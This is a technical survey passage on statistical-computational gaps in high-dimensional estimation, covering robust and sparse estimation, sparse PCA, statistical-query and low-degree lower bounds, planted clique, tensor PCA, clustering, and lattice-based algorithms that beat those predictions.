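Whether there is a sample-size gap for estimating the covariance matrix Σ depends on how the error is measured. Accuracy in relative spectral norm means that the estimated variance is correct to within a constant relative error, such as 10%, in every direction. With unlimited computing time, about d samples are enough, with or without corruption. When a constant fraction of the data is corrupted, the known polynomial-time algorithms need about d². A stricter measure, which also controls the total variation distance between the true and estimated Gaussians, requires about d² samples even from clean data. The known polynomial-time algorithms need no more than that, so there is no gap under this measure.

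In a hard case for the spectral norm, the clean 95% of the points have variance 0.1 along a hidden direction v. The other 5% form two equal groups with variance 1 along v, centred at −4.14 and 4.14. The total variance along v is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × (1 + 17.1) = 1, and the odd moments are 0 by symmetry, so the first three moments match those of N(0, 1). The covariance matrix of the corrupted data is the identity, but a correct estimate must give a variance near 0.1 along v.

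Matching three moments gives an SQ lower bound of nearly d² samples. Let c be a constant between 0 and 1/6, and let the corrupted fraction be of order 1/log d. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an SQ algorithm needs 2^Ω(d^(c/3)) queries if the answers it receives are no more accurate than estimates from about d^(2−5c) samples. The bound holds even in Huber's model, because the adversary only adds points.

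The gap shrinks as corruption decreases. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms needed about ηd² samples. In *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024) reduced this to roughly η²d² + d, which nearly matches a lower bound for low-degree polynomials. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.05, this reduces the number of samples from 5 million to 260,000. At η = 1/√d = 0.01, η²d² equals d, and the gap is essentially closed. More precisely, the algorithm needs η²d^(2+2κ) + d^(1+κ) samples, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time n^O(1/κ), so a smaller κ reduces the number of samples but increases the running time.

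The 2024 algorithm relies on an upper bound on how much any small group of ηn clean samples can contribute to the variance along one direction. A group of that size that contributes more must include corrupted samples. Computing the exact maximum would mean searching all such groups, so the algorithm bounds it with the eigenvalues of larger matrices built from the samples.

If the target error is of order η instead of a constant, the gap for covariance estimation is super-polynomial, as it is for the mean. The known polynomial-time algorithm achieves error of order η log(1/η). To reach O(η), an SQ algorithm needs either d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/η)) queries or a correspondingly accurate answer to at least one query. This gap does not carry over to Huber's model.

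### Sparse means: a gap that corruption creates

Now suppose that at most s coordinates of μ are non-zero. With clean data, averaging the samples and keeping only the largest coordinates is both fast and optimal. For a fixed accuracy, this method needs about s log d samples. With d = 1,000,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,400 samples, ignoring constant factors.

When the data are corrupted, a slow method still succeeds with about s log d samples, but the known polynomial-time methods need about s² log d, or 138,000 in the example. The clean problem has no gap, so the corruption causes it.

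For example, let v be a unit vector with 100 equal non-zero entries. Suppose 90% of the points have mean 0.3v and the adversary gives the other 10% mean −2.7v. The overall average is then zero, which conceals the true mean. The variance along v increases from 1 to 1.81, and ordinary filtering would look for this increase along the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix. But with 138,000 samples in a million dimensions, chance fluctuations alone push the largest eigenvalue to about 14. The filter therefore has to search for a sparse direction with high variance.

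Diakonikolas and colleagues use this kind of example to prove a nearly matching SQ bound. For any constant c between 0 and 1 and a corrupted fraction of s^(−c/4), an SQ algorithm needs either d^Ω(cs^c) queries or an answer as accurate as one computed from about s^(2−3c) samples. The bound also holds in Huber's model. The conjecture that fast algorithms need s² samples came from earlier work on robust sparse estimation, and *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) supports it with reductions.

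### Sparse principal component analysis

Searching for a sparse direction of high variance is a well-known problem in its own right. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most. In the spiked covariance model, the samples come from

N(0, I + βvvᵀ),

where v is a hidden unit vector. The variance is 1 + β along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. In sparse PCA, v has only s non-zero entries, which are all ±1/√s in the simplest version.

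Ordinary PCA does not use the sparsity. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019) recall in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* that the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix contains information about v only if n exceeds d/β². For d = 1,000,000 and β = 1, this requires more than a million samples.

Exhaustive search computes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix restricted to each set of s coordinates, and keeps the set for which it is largest. About s log d/β² samples are enough. When s = 100, this is 1,400 samples, ignoring constant factors, but there are about 10⁴⁴² sets to examine.

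Diagonal thresholding computes the sample variance of each coordinate separately and keeps the coordinates with the largest values. In the example, the 100 relevant coordinates have variance 1 + β/s = 1.01. A sample variance fluctuates by about √(2/n), and the largest of a million such fluctuations is about √(2 log d) ≈ 5 times that. The excess of 0.01 is larger than this once n is above roughly 4s² log d/β², or 550,000 samples. Diagonal thresholding therefore needs far more samples than exhaustive search, but very little computation.

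A more refined method, covariance thresholding, sets all small entries of the covariance matrix to zero before computing the top eigenvector. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), when n is proportional to d, it recovers the non-zero coordinates if s is at most a constant times √n. This removes the logarithm but leaves the s². *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (March 2026) still described it as the best known polynomial-time algorithm. Berthet and Rigollet's reduction from planted clique gave the first evidence that polynomial-time algorithms cannot avoid the s².

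Ding and colleagues show that intermediate methods exist between the two extremes. Their algorithm guesses ℓ of the non-zero coordinates at once, together with their signs:

1. List all vectors u with ℓ entries equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0.
2. Use half of the samples to compute the average of (u·x)² for each u, and keep the u with the largest average.
3. Form the covariance matrix of the other half, subtract the identity and multiply the result by u. The large entries of the product reveal all the non-zero coordinates of v.

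For pure noise, the expected average in step 2 is ℓ. If all ℓ guesses are right, it is ℓ + βℓ²/s, a relative increase of βℓ/s. There are about d^ℓ candidates, so the largest relative increase by chance is about √(4ℓ log d/n). The correct guesses stand out when

n > 4s² log d/(β²ℓ).

Doubling ℓ therefore halves the number of samples but squares the number of candidates. For d = 1,000,000, s = 100 and β = 1, the formula gives:

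| Coordinates guessed at once (ℓ) | Samples, about | Candidates, about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550,000 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 280,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 110,000 | 10²⁹ |
| 10 | 55,000 | 10⁵⁶ |
| 100 | 5,500 | 10⁴⁷² |

The row for ℓ = 1 is diagonal thresholding, and the row for ℓ = 100 is a version of exhaustive search. The running time is d^O(ℓ), which is less than exponential in d when ℓ is a small power of d. Low-degree polynomials give evidence that no algorithm can substantially improve on this trade-off between running time and sample size. *A greedy anytime algorithm for sparse PCA* (2019) achieved essentially the same trade-off with a different algorithm, which runs longer as the signal weakens.

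### Faster algorithms, but the same number of samples

The spiked model assumes that the noise has equal variance in every direction, and simple methods can fail without this assumption. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) constructs a covariance matrix for which covariance thresholding returns a vector perpendicular to v at least half the time, even when the number of samples is a large constant times s² log d.

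A semidefinite program (a convex optimization problem over matrices) can handle general covariance matrices, but existing solvers need at least about d⁴ steps. Slow solvers also slow down robust sparse mean estimation. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (2019) notes that one earlier method had to solve a convex relaxation of sparse PCA several times in each round.

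*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, September 2026) replaced the semidefinite program with a search that takes d² + d·s^O(log s) steps, up to constant factors. The algorithm links strongly correlated coordinates and looks for the sparse direction among coordinates that are a few links apart. It either rules out a high-variance direction with s non-zero entries or returns weaker evidence of high variance. This evidence is either a direction with up to order s² non-zero entries or a matrix of the relaxed form that the semidefinite program uses. For d = 1,000,000, d² is 10¹² and d⁴ is 10²⁴, but the reduction is this large only when s is very small.

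The resulting filter estimates a sparse mean with error η, up to logarithmic factors, from about s² log d/η² samples. Iakovidis and Pensia also fixed a mistake in earlier proofs, which had applied a standard inequality to non-Gaussian data it does not cover. They therefore gave the first valid proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can reach this accuracy for all distributions with identity covariance and Gaussian-like tails, using a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with d. They describe the s² factor in the sample count as the conjectured optimum for fast algorithms.

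The table below compares the problems, ignoring constants. In every row except the first, the target accuracy, signal strength and corrupted fraction are fixed.

| Problem | Samples if computing is free | Best polynomial-time result | Lower bound or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted mean, error O(η) | d/η² | Error η√log(1/η) from d/η² samples | SQ: d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/η)) queries for error O(η) |
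| Corrupted covariance, spectral norm | d | d² samples | SQ: nearly d² samples |
| Clean sparse mean | s log d | s log d samples | No gap |
| Corrupted sparse mean | s log d | s² log d samples | SQ: nearly s² samples |
| Sparse PCA | s log d | s² log d samples, or s² if n is proportional to d | Planted clique and low-degree polynomials: about s² samples |

### What a few labels change

Sparse clustering has a similar gap. The task is to recover k groups from n data points when the group centres differ in only s coordinates. Even and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the fact that a fast algorithm has to find these coordinates before it can cluster the points, which requires a squared separation of order s/√n. An exhaustive search can choose the groups and the coordinates together. Once the groups are known, finding the coordinates requires a squared separation of only s√k/n. For n =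 10,000 and k = 4, this is 50 times smaller, ignoring logarithms.

Labels on a few of the points provide some of this group information in advance. Azar and Nadler (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification*, study two equally common groups with identity covariance. Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. Subtract the average of one labelled group from that of the other, and keep the coordinates with the largest differences. Most irrelevant coordinates drop out, while nearly all the relevant ones remain.
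2. Run PCA on the unlabelled points, using only the remaining coordinates, and keep the s largest entries of the top eigenvector.
3. Run PCA again on those s coordinates to obtain the direction that separates the groups, and use the labels to decide which side belongs to which group.

Suppose s = d^α with α < 1/2, and let λ be a quarter of the squared distance between the two centres. Labelled data alone identify the relevant coordinates once there are more than about (1 − α)·2s log d/λ labels. Unlabelled data alone are enough for a fast algorithm when there are on the order of s²/λ² points. For any γ between 1 and 2, the combined method needs only about s^γ/λ² unlabelled points and more than (1 − γα)·2s log d/λ labels.

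For d = 100,000, s = 100 and λ = 3, a method using only labelled data would need about 460 labels. With γ = 1.5, the combined method needs about 310 labels and a tenth as many unlabelled points as a fast algorithm would need without labels. If the low-degree prediction is correct, no fast algorithm can succeed in this range with only one kind of data.

The gap remains when there are too few labels. With fewer than (1/2 − α)·2s log d/λ labels, or about 77 in the example, low-degree polynomials cannot even detect that there are two groups unless n reaches order s²/λ². Between 77 and 310 labels, the labelled points are enough to show that the groups differ, but Azar and Nadler conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the relevant coordinates with this many unlabelled points.

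They also tested the method in simulations with the same d, s and λ, using 200 labels and varying numbers of unlabelled points. The best possible classifier, which knows both centres, has an error rate of 4.2%. The combined methods came close to this rate, while those that used only the labelled or only the unlabelled points had much higher ones.

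## Checking the result with low-degree polynomials and other methods

As noted earlier, the oracle's adversarial errors can make an SQ lower bound too pessimistic. The bound can also be too optimistic, because a query may use a function that nobody knows how to compute in polynomial time.

The most common second check uses the low-degree polynomial tests introduced earlier. For a graph with one variable per pair of vertices, the number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 and the number of triangles has degree 3. Such a polynomial can combine many samples, and the noise in its input is random rather than chosen by an adversary.

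### The low-degree advantage

The low-degree advantage measures how well the best such polynomial can do. For degree D it is

Adv_D = max over f of (E_planted[f] − E_null[f]) / √Var_null[f],

where f ranges over all polynomials of degree at most D. Wein does not subtract the null average, which adds exactly 1 to the square of the advantage.

If Adv_D stays bounded as the problem grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates the two distributions. Strong separation means that the gap between the polynomial's means under the two distributions is many times its standard deviation under either one. If Adv_D tends to zero, even weak separation fails. However, a large advantage does not prove that detection is possible. Suppose a polynomial reaches a million null standard deviations on one planted data set in a thousand and behaves like noise on the rest. Its mean shifts by a thousand null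 standard deviations, but it detects the structure in only 0.1% of planted data sets. Researchers handle such cases by excluding the rare event from the planted distribution and recomputing the advantage.

The maximum has an explicit formula. Take non-constant polynomials h₁, h₂, … of degree at most D that have mean 0 and variance 1 under the null and are uncorrelated with one another. If there are enough of them, every f is a constant plus a sum of terms cᵢhᵢ. The shift in its mean is the sum of cᵢE_planted[hᵢ], and its null variance is the sum of cᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when each cᵢ is proportional to E_planted[hᵢ], which gives

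Adv_D² = Σᵢ (E_planted[hᵢ])².

When the null data have independent entries, the hᵢ are easy to write down.

### Why degree log n stands in for polynomial time

A polynomial of fixed degree has polynomially many terms, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. But many fast algorithms correspond to polynomials of somewhat higher degree, and the degree needed for eigenvalue methods indicates how much higher.

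Suppose an N × N symmetric matrix M, computed from the data, has all its eigenvalues between −1 and 1 under the null and one eigenvalue of 1 + ε under the planted distribution. The trace of M^(2t), which is the sum of the 2t-th powers of the eigenvalues, is a polynomial of degree 2t in the entries of M. It is at most N under the null and at least (1 + ε)^(2t) under the planted distribution. The second bound exceeds N once 2t is larger than log N / log(1 + ε), so degree 98 is enough for N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. The required degree grows with the logarithm of the problem size.

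A typical polynomial of that degree has too many terms to evaluate in polynomial time, but repeated matrix multiplication computes this one quickly. Researchers therefore try to prove lower bounds for degrees somewhat above log n, to cover eigenvalue methods as well as tests that count small patterns. More generally, degree D is a proxy for a running time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

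This correspondence is only a rule of thumb, because the precise version that Hopkins conjectured in 2018 is false. Still, Wein lists dozens of problems in which the degree required matches the best known running time.

### The calculation for planted clique

For planted clique, the calculation takes three steps. It is simplest when each vertex joins the clique independently with probability K/N, so that the clique has about K vertices.

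1. Mark edges +1 and missing edges −1, as in the signed pattern counts described earlier. Under the null, the marks are independent fair coin tosses. For every non-empty set S of at most D pairs, let h_S be the product of the marks in S. These products have mean 0 and variance 1, and products for different sets are uncorrelated.
2. Suppose the pairs in S touch v vertices. If all v belong to the clique, the product is 1. Otherwise at least one mark is still a fair coin toss, and the average is 0. So E_planted[h_S] = (K/N)^v.
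3. Square these averages and add them up, grouped by v. There are at most N^v/v! ways to choose the vertices. Writing g(v) for the number of ways to touch all v of them with at most D pairs,

Adv_D² ≤ Σ_v (g(v)/v!) · (K²/N)^v.

The advantage depends on the clique size only through K²/N. The term for v = 2 is ½(K²/N)² and corresponds to counting edges. For N = 10,000 and K = 300, it gives an advantage of 6.4, which matches the six standard deviations in the earlier edge count. For K = 30, a clique that exhaustive search could find, counting edges gives an advantage of 0.064, and allowing every pattern of up to nine edges raises it only to about 0.07.

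If K = N^(1/2−δ), each additional vertex divides a term by N^(2δ). As long as D is somewhat below log² N, the number of patterns grows too slowly to make up for this, so the advantage tends to zero. Counting edges succeeds when K is larger than √N by a power of N, so the threshold is √N.

The degree limit of about log² N also fits the known algorithms. A clique on about log N vertices has on the order of log² N edges, so a polynomial of that degree can search for such cliques, as the slow search in N^O(log N) steps does.

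Wein recommends always proving, as well, that low-degree polynomials succeed where fast algorithms are known to work. If they failed there too, their failure below the threshold would be weak evidence of hardness.

### When SQ and low-degree bounds agree

The SQ bound for the bipartite version of planted clique gives the same threshold of √N. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) explain why such agreement is common in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*. They consider polynomials whose terms each involve at most r samples and a limited number of coordinates from each sample. With one kind of exception, if these polynomials fail to detect the structure with rm samples, an SQ algorithm needs on the order of 2^(r/2) queries to VSTAT(m/3). This number is super-polynomial when r grows faster than the logarithm of the dimension. Conversely, with another kind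 of exception, if such a polynomial succeeds with m samples, statistical dimension gives a lower bound of only about 2^O(r) queries.

Two problems about linear equations show why the exceptions are necessary.

In one example, each sample is a batch of 10d equations in d unknown bits, with three unknowns per equation. Under the null distribution, the right-hand sides are random. Under the planted distribution, a hidden assignment satisfies 99% of the equations. A single query that checks whether any assignment satisfies 99% of a batch distinguishes the two distributions. But no known polynomial-time algorithm can perform this check on one batch, and the standard conjecture is that fast algorithms need about √d batches. The theorem therefore requires that no test, however slow, detects the structure very strongly from only r samples.

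The other problem extends the hidden-parity example to linear equations modulo a prime q. In the planted case, a hidden assignment satisfies all the equations. Gaussian elimination again needs only about d samples, while an SQ algorithm needs about q^d queries. Elimination combines d samples in a way that no function of fewer samples can reproduce, so the theorem must also exclude structure that can be seen only by combining many samples.

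Adding noise removes both exceptions if the null has independent coordinates and a few samples do not give too strong a test. Replacing each coordinate with a fresh null value with probability ρ multiplies the part of a signal that depends jointly on j coordinates by (1 − ρ)^j, so anything that only high-degree functions can detect fades away. Some problems need no added noise, including those where every distribution is a Gaussian with identity covariance. If the null is centred at 0 and two alternatives are centred at u and v, their correlation is exp(u·v) − 1. Its power series starts with u·v, the degree-1 part, so a signal cannot be confined to high degrees.

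The theorem lets researchers transfer bounds between the SQ and low-degree methods. Brennan and colleagues used it to convert the SQ bound for separated Gaussian mixtures into a low-degree one. For k ≤ d^0.2 components and fewer than d^Ω(k) samples, a successful polynomial must have terms that combine at least a fixed power of d samples.

They also proposed a standard way to apply SQ bounds to problems with a single observation, which is to replace that observation with many noisier ones. For example, one draw from N(u, I) is equivalent to m draws from N(u/√m, I). A standard is needed because different multi-sample versions of the same problem can have very different SQ complexities.

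The equivalence is between two methods of proving lower bounds, and it does not turn every fast polynomial test into an equally good SQ algorithm. The obvious conversion estimates each term of the polynomial with queries, but the oracle's errors can add up in the worst possible way, which can raise the number of samples from m to a power of m that grows with r.

### A signal that the oracle can hide

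The loss is easy to see in tensor PCA, the four-dimensional array problem mentioned earlier. Each sample is a p × p × p × p array of independent standard Gaussian noise plus a fixed signal v₁⊗v₂⊗v₃⊗v₄, where the v's are unit vectors (all equal in the symmetric version). With unlimited computing, a number of samples proportional to p is enough to estimate the signal.

A spectral method averages the samples, rearranges the average into a p² × p² matrix and computes its top singular vectors. The signal has singular value 1, and the largest singular value of the noise is about 2p/√n. The method starts to work when n is around p², or 10,000 for p = 100. At n = 40,000, the largest singular value of the noise alone is about 1, and adding the signal raises the top singular value to about 1.25.

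Dudeja and Hsu (2020), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Tensor PCA*, determined what SQ algorithms with polynomially many queries can do, up to small powers of p:

| Task | Samples for SQ algorithms | For p = 100 | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a symmetric signal | p² | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Estimate a symmetric signal | p³ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| Detect or estimate a signal with four different vectors | p⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |

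Simple queries explain the exponents. If the signal has four different vectors with entries ±0.1, each entry of the array has a signal of only ±0.0001. The oracle can answer 0 for every entry until n reaches about 10⁸. For a symmetric signal, an algorithm can first add up entries whose signals have the same sign. Summing all entries with indices (a, b, i, i) over i gives a signal of ±0.01 and noise with standard deviation 10, so a million samples are enough to estimate it. Summing over both pairs of indices gives a signal of 1 and noise of 100, which takes only 10,000 samples but shows only that a signal exists. When the four vectors differ, their signs do not line up, so such sums mostly cancel.

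The spectral method relies on the noise having no preferred direction, but an oracle can choose errors that do have one. The effect is clearest in the matrix version of the problem, where the signal is vvᵀ. Let p = 100 and n = 1,000, and multiply the average matrix by a random unit vector, which typically has an overlap of 0.1 with v. The result contains a signal of length 0.1 along v and a noise vector of length about 0.32. Because the noise points in a random direction, only about 0.03 of it lies along v, so the signal is larger in that direction and further multiplications amplify it. An oracle can direct errors of the same total size against v and cancel the signal. Preventing this requires n to be larger than p² instead of p.

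Low-degree polynomials do not have this weakness. For a hidden signal X in standard Gaussian noise, the general formula becomes

Adv_D² = Σ_{t=1}^{D} E[(X·X′)^t]/t!,

where X′ is an independent copy of X. Here n samples carry the same information as one array with signal √n·v⊗v⊗v⊗v, so for a symmetric signal X·X′ = n(v·v′)⁴. If the entries of v are random signs divided by √p, the first term is about 3n/p². With four different vectors, the first term that does not vanish is n²/(2p⁴). Both become large at n of order p², which agrees with the spectral method. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*

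A 2022 paper lists several other efficient methods that reach the same order, including sum-of-squares relaxations and higher-order versions of belief propagation, and describes this order as the conjectured optimum for polynomial time.

This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, because statistical dimension gives a valid SQ bound but not always the best one. For arrays of order 3, Brennan and colleagues obtain a bound of about p^(3/2) samples, which matches the best algorithms. Dudeja and Hsu use a sharper criterion and obtain p², the true requirement for SQ algorithms. The sharper bound is therefore a worse prediction of how many samples the best algorithms need, but it still describes what happens to methods that cannot rely on the noise being perfectly random.

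### Three further kinds of evidence

The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a family of semidefinite programs that become stronger and slower as a degree parameter r increases, with a running time of about n^O(r). These programs include many convex relaxations and often tolerate adversarial corruption, so their failure is strong evidence that a problem is hard. For planted clique, they fail when the clique size is below order √N. But the usual bound concerns certifying that a random graph has no large clique, and certification can be harder than detection. For example, in random graphs where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, detecting a planted colouring with a large number c of colours becomes easy once each vertex has more than c² neighbours. According to Wein, certifying that no such colouring exists becomes easy only above 4c² neighbours. The programs are also rarely practical.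 Maleki and colleagues quote an estimate that degree 6 with 100 variables would take about a petabyte of memory.

The overlap gap property explains hardness geometrically. A problem has this property if any two good solutions have either a lot or very little in common. An algorithm that changes its solution in small steps then has to pass through bad solutions to reach a distant good one. In problems with a planted structure, the relevant overlap is between a solution and that structure. This evidence covers local search and some random-walk methods that low-degree bounds do not formally rule out. However, it depends on which function the search optimises and which solutions it may visit. For planted clique, the natural version suggests a threshold clique size of N^(2/3), or about 460 vertices for N = 10,000, although fast algorithms work at around 100. Letting the search use sets larger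 than the clique moves the threshold to √N. The shortest-path problem can also have an overlap gap, even though it is easy to solve.

Approximate message passing repeatedly updates the estimate of each unknown from the current estimates of the others. Formulas from statistical physics predict its error exactly for very large problems, including constant factors that most other methods miss. This prediction implies hardness only if no fast algorithm does better. Slower polynomial-time algorithms outperform message passing on planted clique, where it finds only cliques larger than 0.61√N, and spectral methods outperform it on tensor PCA. Wein attributes such failures to the lack of a setting that would let message passing handle a weaker signal by running longer. Many researchers believe message passing is optimal for a rank-one signal in a noisy matrix, but Maleki and colleagues note that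 the low-degree proof covers only polynomials of constant degree.

### Low-degree bounds for clustering

Clustering allows a comparison of the message-passing and low-degree predictions. Even and colleagues study n points from k equally common spherical Gaussians in d dimensions. Let S be half the squared distance between the two closest centres, with the noise variance set to 1. Message-passing calculations for fixed k had led researchers to conjecture that clustering is hard for fast algorithms when S is below √(dk²/n).

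The low-degree analysis estimates a number x instead of the whole partition, because polynomials output numbers. x is 1 if the first two points belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Without looking at the data, the best guess is 1/k, with mean squared error 1/k − 1/k². An accurate clustering would give a much better estimate. The low-degree analysis bounds recovery directly, whereas known SQ bounds for recovery always go through a detection problem and so cannot show that recovery is harder than detection.

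The hard instances have centres with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance S/d. Let

ζ = (S²/d) · max(D¹⁸, n/k²).

If ζ < 1 and d ≥ D⁵, every polynomial of degree at most D has a mean squared error of at least

1/k − (1/k²) · [1 + ζ/(1 − √ζ)³].

For k = 100 and ζ = 0.25, the best polynomial can therefore reduce the error of the constant guess by only about 2%. With D slightly above log n, this gives the low-degree threshold quoted earlier for spherical mixtures, which is the smaller of √(dk²/n) and √d, up to logarithmic factors.

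The proof bounds the correlation between x and any polynomial by a sum of squared cumulants. A joint cumulant measures dependence among several variables and is zero if the variables split into two independent sets. Even and colleagues first condition on the group labels, which leaves only cumulants of pairs of equal centre coordinates. For a pattern that involves an even number m of points and two coordinates of each, conditioning improves the bound from order 1/k to order 1/k^(m−1). An earlier proof without this step worked only for d ≥ n.

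The explicit conditions are far from practical sizes. For n = 10⁶, log n is about 14, so D⁵ is about 500,000 and D¹⁸ is about 3 × 10²⁰. The theorem describes how the threshold scales and does not certify that a particular data set is hard. Ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors, the predicted values of S are:

| d | n | k | Unlimited computing | Low-degree threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
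| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 100 | 26 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10,000 | 310 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10 | 2.5 | 0.3, so no gap |

With 100 groups, a semidefinite relaxation of k-means reaches the low-degree threshold up to a constant factor. The message-passing conjecture fails when k is much larger than √n. With 10,000 groups, for example, extending it would give a threshold of 10,000, but clustering by distance works once S is of order √(d log n), which is a few thousand here. For smaller k, the low-degree bound supports the conjecture, including its exact constant when n/k² exceeds a large power of log n.

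The top eigenvectors of the data carry information about the centres only above that constant. There, the spectral projection described earlier keeps a fixed share of the signal, and clustering by distance or Liu and Li's tensor method can then recover the groups in most remaining cases. Even and colleagues left one region open, where d is at most n/k and n lies between k² and some large power of k. Carpentier and Verzelen's later results for more groups than dimensions address part of it.

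The gap widens if the columns of the data matrix also form groups, a problem called biclustering. Suppose there are a million rows in 100 groups and a million columns in 100 groups, with the separation between row groups and between column groups measured on the same scale as S. An exhaustive search can recover the row groups when both separations are of order 1, up to logarithmic factors, because it uses both groupings at once. The low-degree bound suggests that a fast algorithm needs at least one of the separations to be about 100, either to cluster the rows directly or to cluster the columns first and then average the columns within each group.

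## Algorithms that beat the predicted limits

SQ and low-degree bounds have predicted many computational thresholds correctly, but fast algorithms have beaten some of the predictions. The oldest of these algorithms exploit exact algebraic relations in the data and fail when the data contain a little noise. Since 2025, researchers have also found algorithms that tolerate noise. Their work has disproved the main conjecture linking low-degree polynomials to all fast algorithms.

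### Solving equations, and what noise does to them

For the hidden parity on 50 bits, an SQ algorithm with tolerance 0.001 needs at least a billion queries, although about 60 strings determine the hidden set S. Gaussian elimination finds S from those strings. Describe S by 50 unknown bits, with sᵢ = 1 if position i belongs to S. A string x with an even number of ones in S gives the equation

x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + x₅₀s₅₀ = 0 (mod 2).

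Elimination uses one equation to remove one unknown from all the other equations, then repeats with the next unknown. Sixty strings almost always leave a single non-zero solution, which is S. If the strings are pure noise, there is usually no non-zero solution, so the same calculation solves the detection problem.

Suppose that 5% of the strings break the parity rule. One bad equation is enough to exclude the true S, and 60 strings contain three bad ones on average. At this size, an algorithm can try random batches of 50 strings until one gives a set that fits most of the remaining data, because each batch has about an 8% chance of containing no bad string. But for strings of 1,000 bits, the chance that a batch of 1,000 is clean is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Elimination also magnifies errors, because it adds equations together. If each equation is wrong with probability 5%, the sum of 100 equations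 is correct with probability 50.001%, barely better than chance.

The prediction can be far off when each equation has only three unknowns. With 10,000 unknowns in the whole system, elimination detects a hidden solution from slightly more than 10,000 equations, while low-degree polynomials need about 10,000^(3/2), or a million. Researchers believe that every fast algorithm needs about a million equations if a small constant fraction of them is wrong. Wein therefore calls the low-degree figure a robust threshold and suggests that it can be more meaningful than the true threshold.

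### Lattice reduction

Lattice reduction beats the prediction for two parallel pancakes of zero thickness. Each sample lies at exactly 1 or −1 along the hidden direction v and is Gaussian noise in the perpendicular directions. Low-degree polynomials need about d² samples. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) and *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) independently gave polynomial-time algorithms that need only d + 1 samples.

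The algorithms start from the fact that d + 1 vectors in d dimensions always satisfy a linear relation. For d = 2, take the samples a = (0.2, 1.1), b = (−1.4, −0.2) and c = (1.16, 0.38). They satisfy

−a + 4b + 5c = 0.

Taking the inner product with v gives −t₁ + 4t₂ + 5t₃ = 0, where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the samples' positions along v, each equal to 1 or −1. The only solutions are (1, −1, 1) and its negative. Solving v·a = 1 and v·b = −1 then gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

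In d dimensions, the coefficients cᵢ of the relation are real numbers that follow from the samples. The task is to find signs tᵢ with Σ cᵢtᵢ = 0, and there are 2^(d+1) sign patterns to choose from. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, avoids trying them all. Its input is a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. In polynomial time it finds a non-zero lattice vector at most 2^O(d) times as long as the shortest one. Diakonikolas and Kane apply it to lists of whole numbers, with squared length

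Q(t) = Σ tᵢ² + M(Σ cᵢtᵢ)²,

where M is enormous. Any list that violates the relation even slightly is very long. If M is large enough, the only lists short enough for LLL to return are multiples of the true sign pattern.

The method works only if the pancakes are extremely thin. If they have some thickness, the true signs satisfy the relation only approximately. LLL may return whole numbers as large as 2^O(d), and there are 2^O(d²) lists of such numbers. By chance, one of these lists satisfies the relation to within about 2^(−O(d²)), so the thickness must be smaller than that. Diakonikolas and Kane raise the tolerance to 2^(−O(d)) by using 2d samples. A list must then satisfy d relations at once, so fewer lists match by chance. Even 2^(−d) is about 10⁻³⁰ for d = 100, whereas the pancakes in the earlier examples had a standard deviation of about 0.3.

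Zadik and colleagues note that the method already fails at thickness of order 1/d^c, for a constant c, and that this noisy version is hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. They also prove that d − 1 samples do not determine v exactly even when all the signs are known, so the algorithm uses at most one sample more than necessary.

Diakonikolas and Kane's method handles more than two pancakes, at any k exact positions or in k extremely narrow intervals, as long as the algorithm is given their locations. A claimed gap for a mixture with hidden structure along one direction should therefore specify the thickness of its components, because the claim is false at zero thickness but unaffected by these algorithms at thickness 0.3.

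### The low-degree conjecture

Elimination and lattice reduction both fail under small amounts of noise, which low-degree polynomials usually tolerate. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins turned this contrast into a precise conjecture. For graphs on N vertices, it has four conditions:

- Under the null, each pair of vertices is joined independently with probability 1/2.
- Relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution.
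- For some constant c > 0, the low-degree advantage stays bounded at degree (log N)^(1+c) or higher.
- The data contain noise: after the planted graph is complete, a fair coin toss replaces each entry with a fixed probability ρ > 0.

The conjecture stated that no polynomial-time algorithm then achieves strong detection. A more general version equated degree D with a running time of roughly N^D.

The noise condition excludes some familiar problems, including planted clique, which Wein lists as noiseless in Hopkins's sense. Resampling 10% of the pairs in a graph with a planted clique removes about 5% of the clique's edges and leaves a dense subgraph. Even if the conjecture had been true, it would have covered only this noisy version of the problem.

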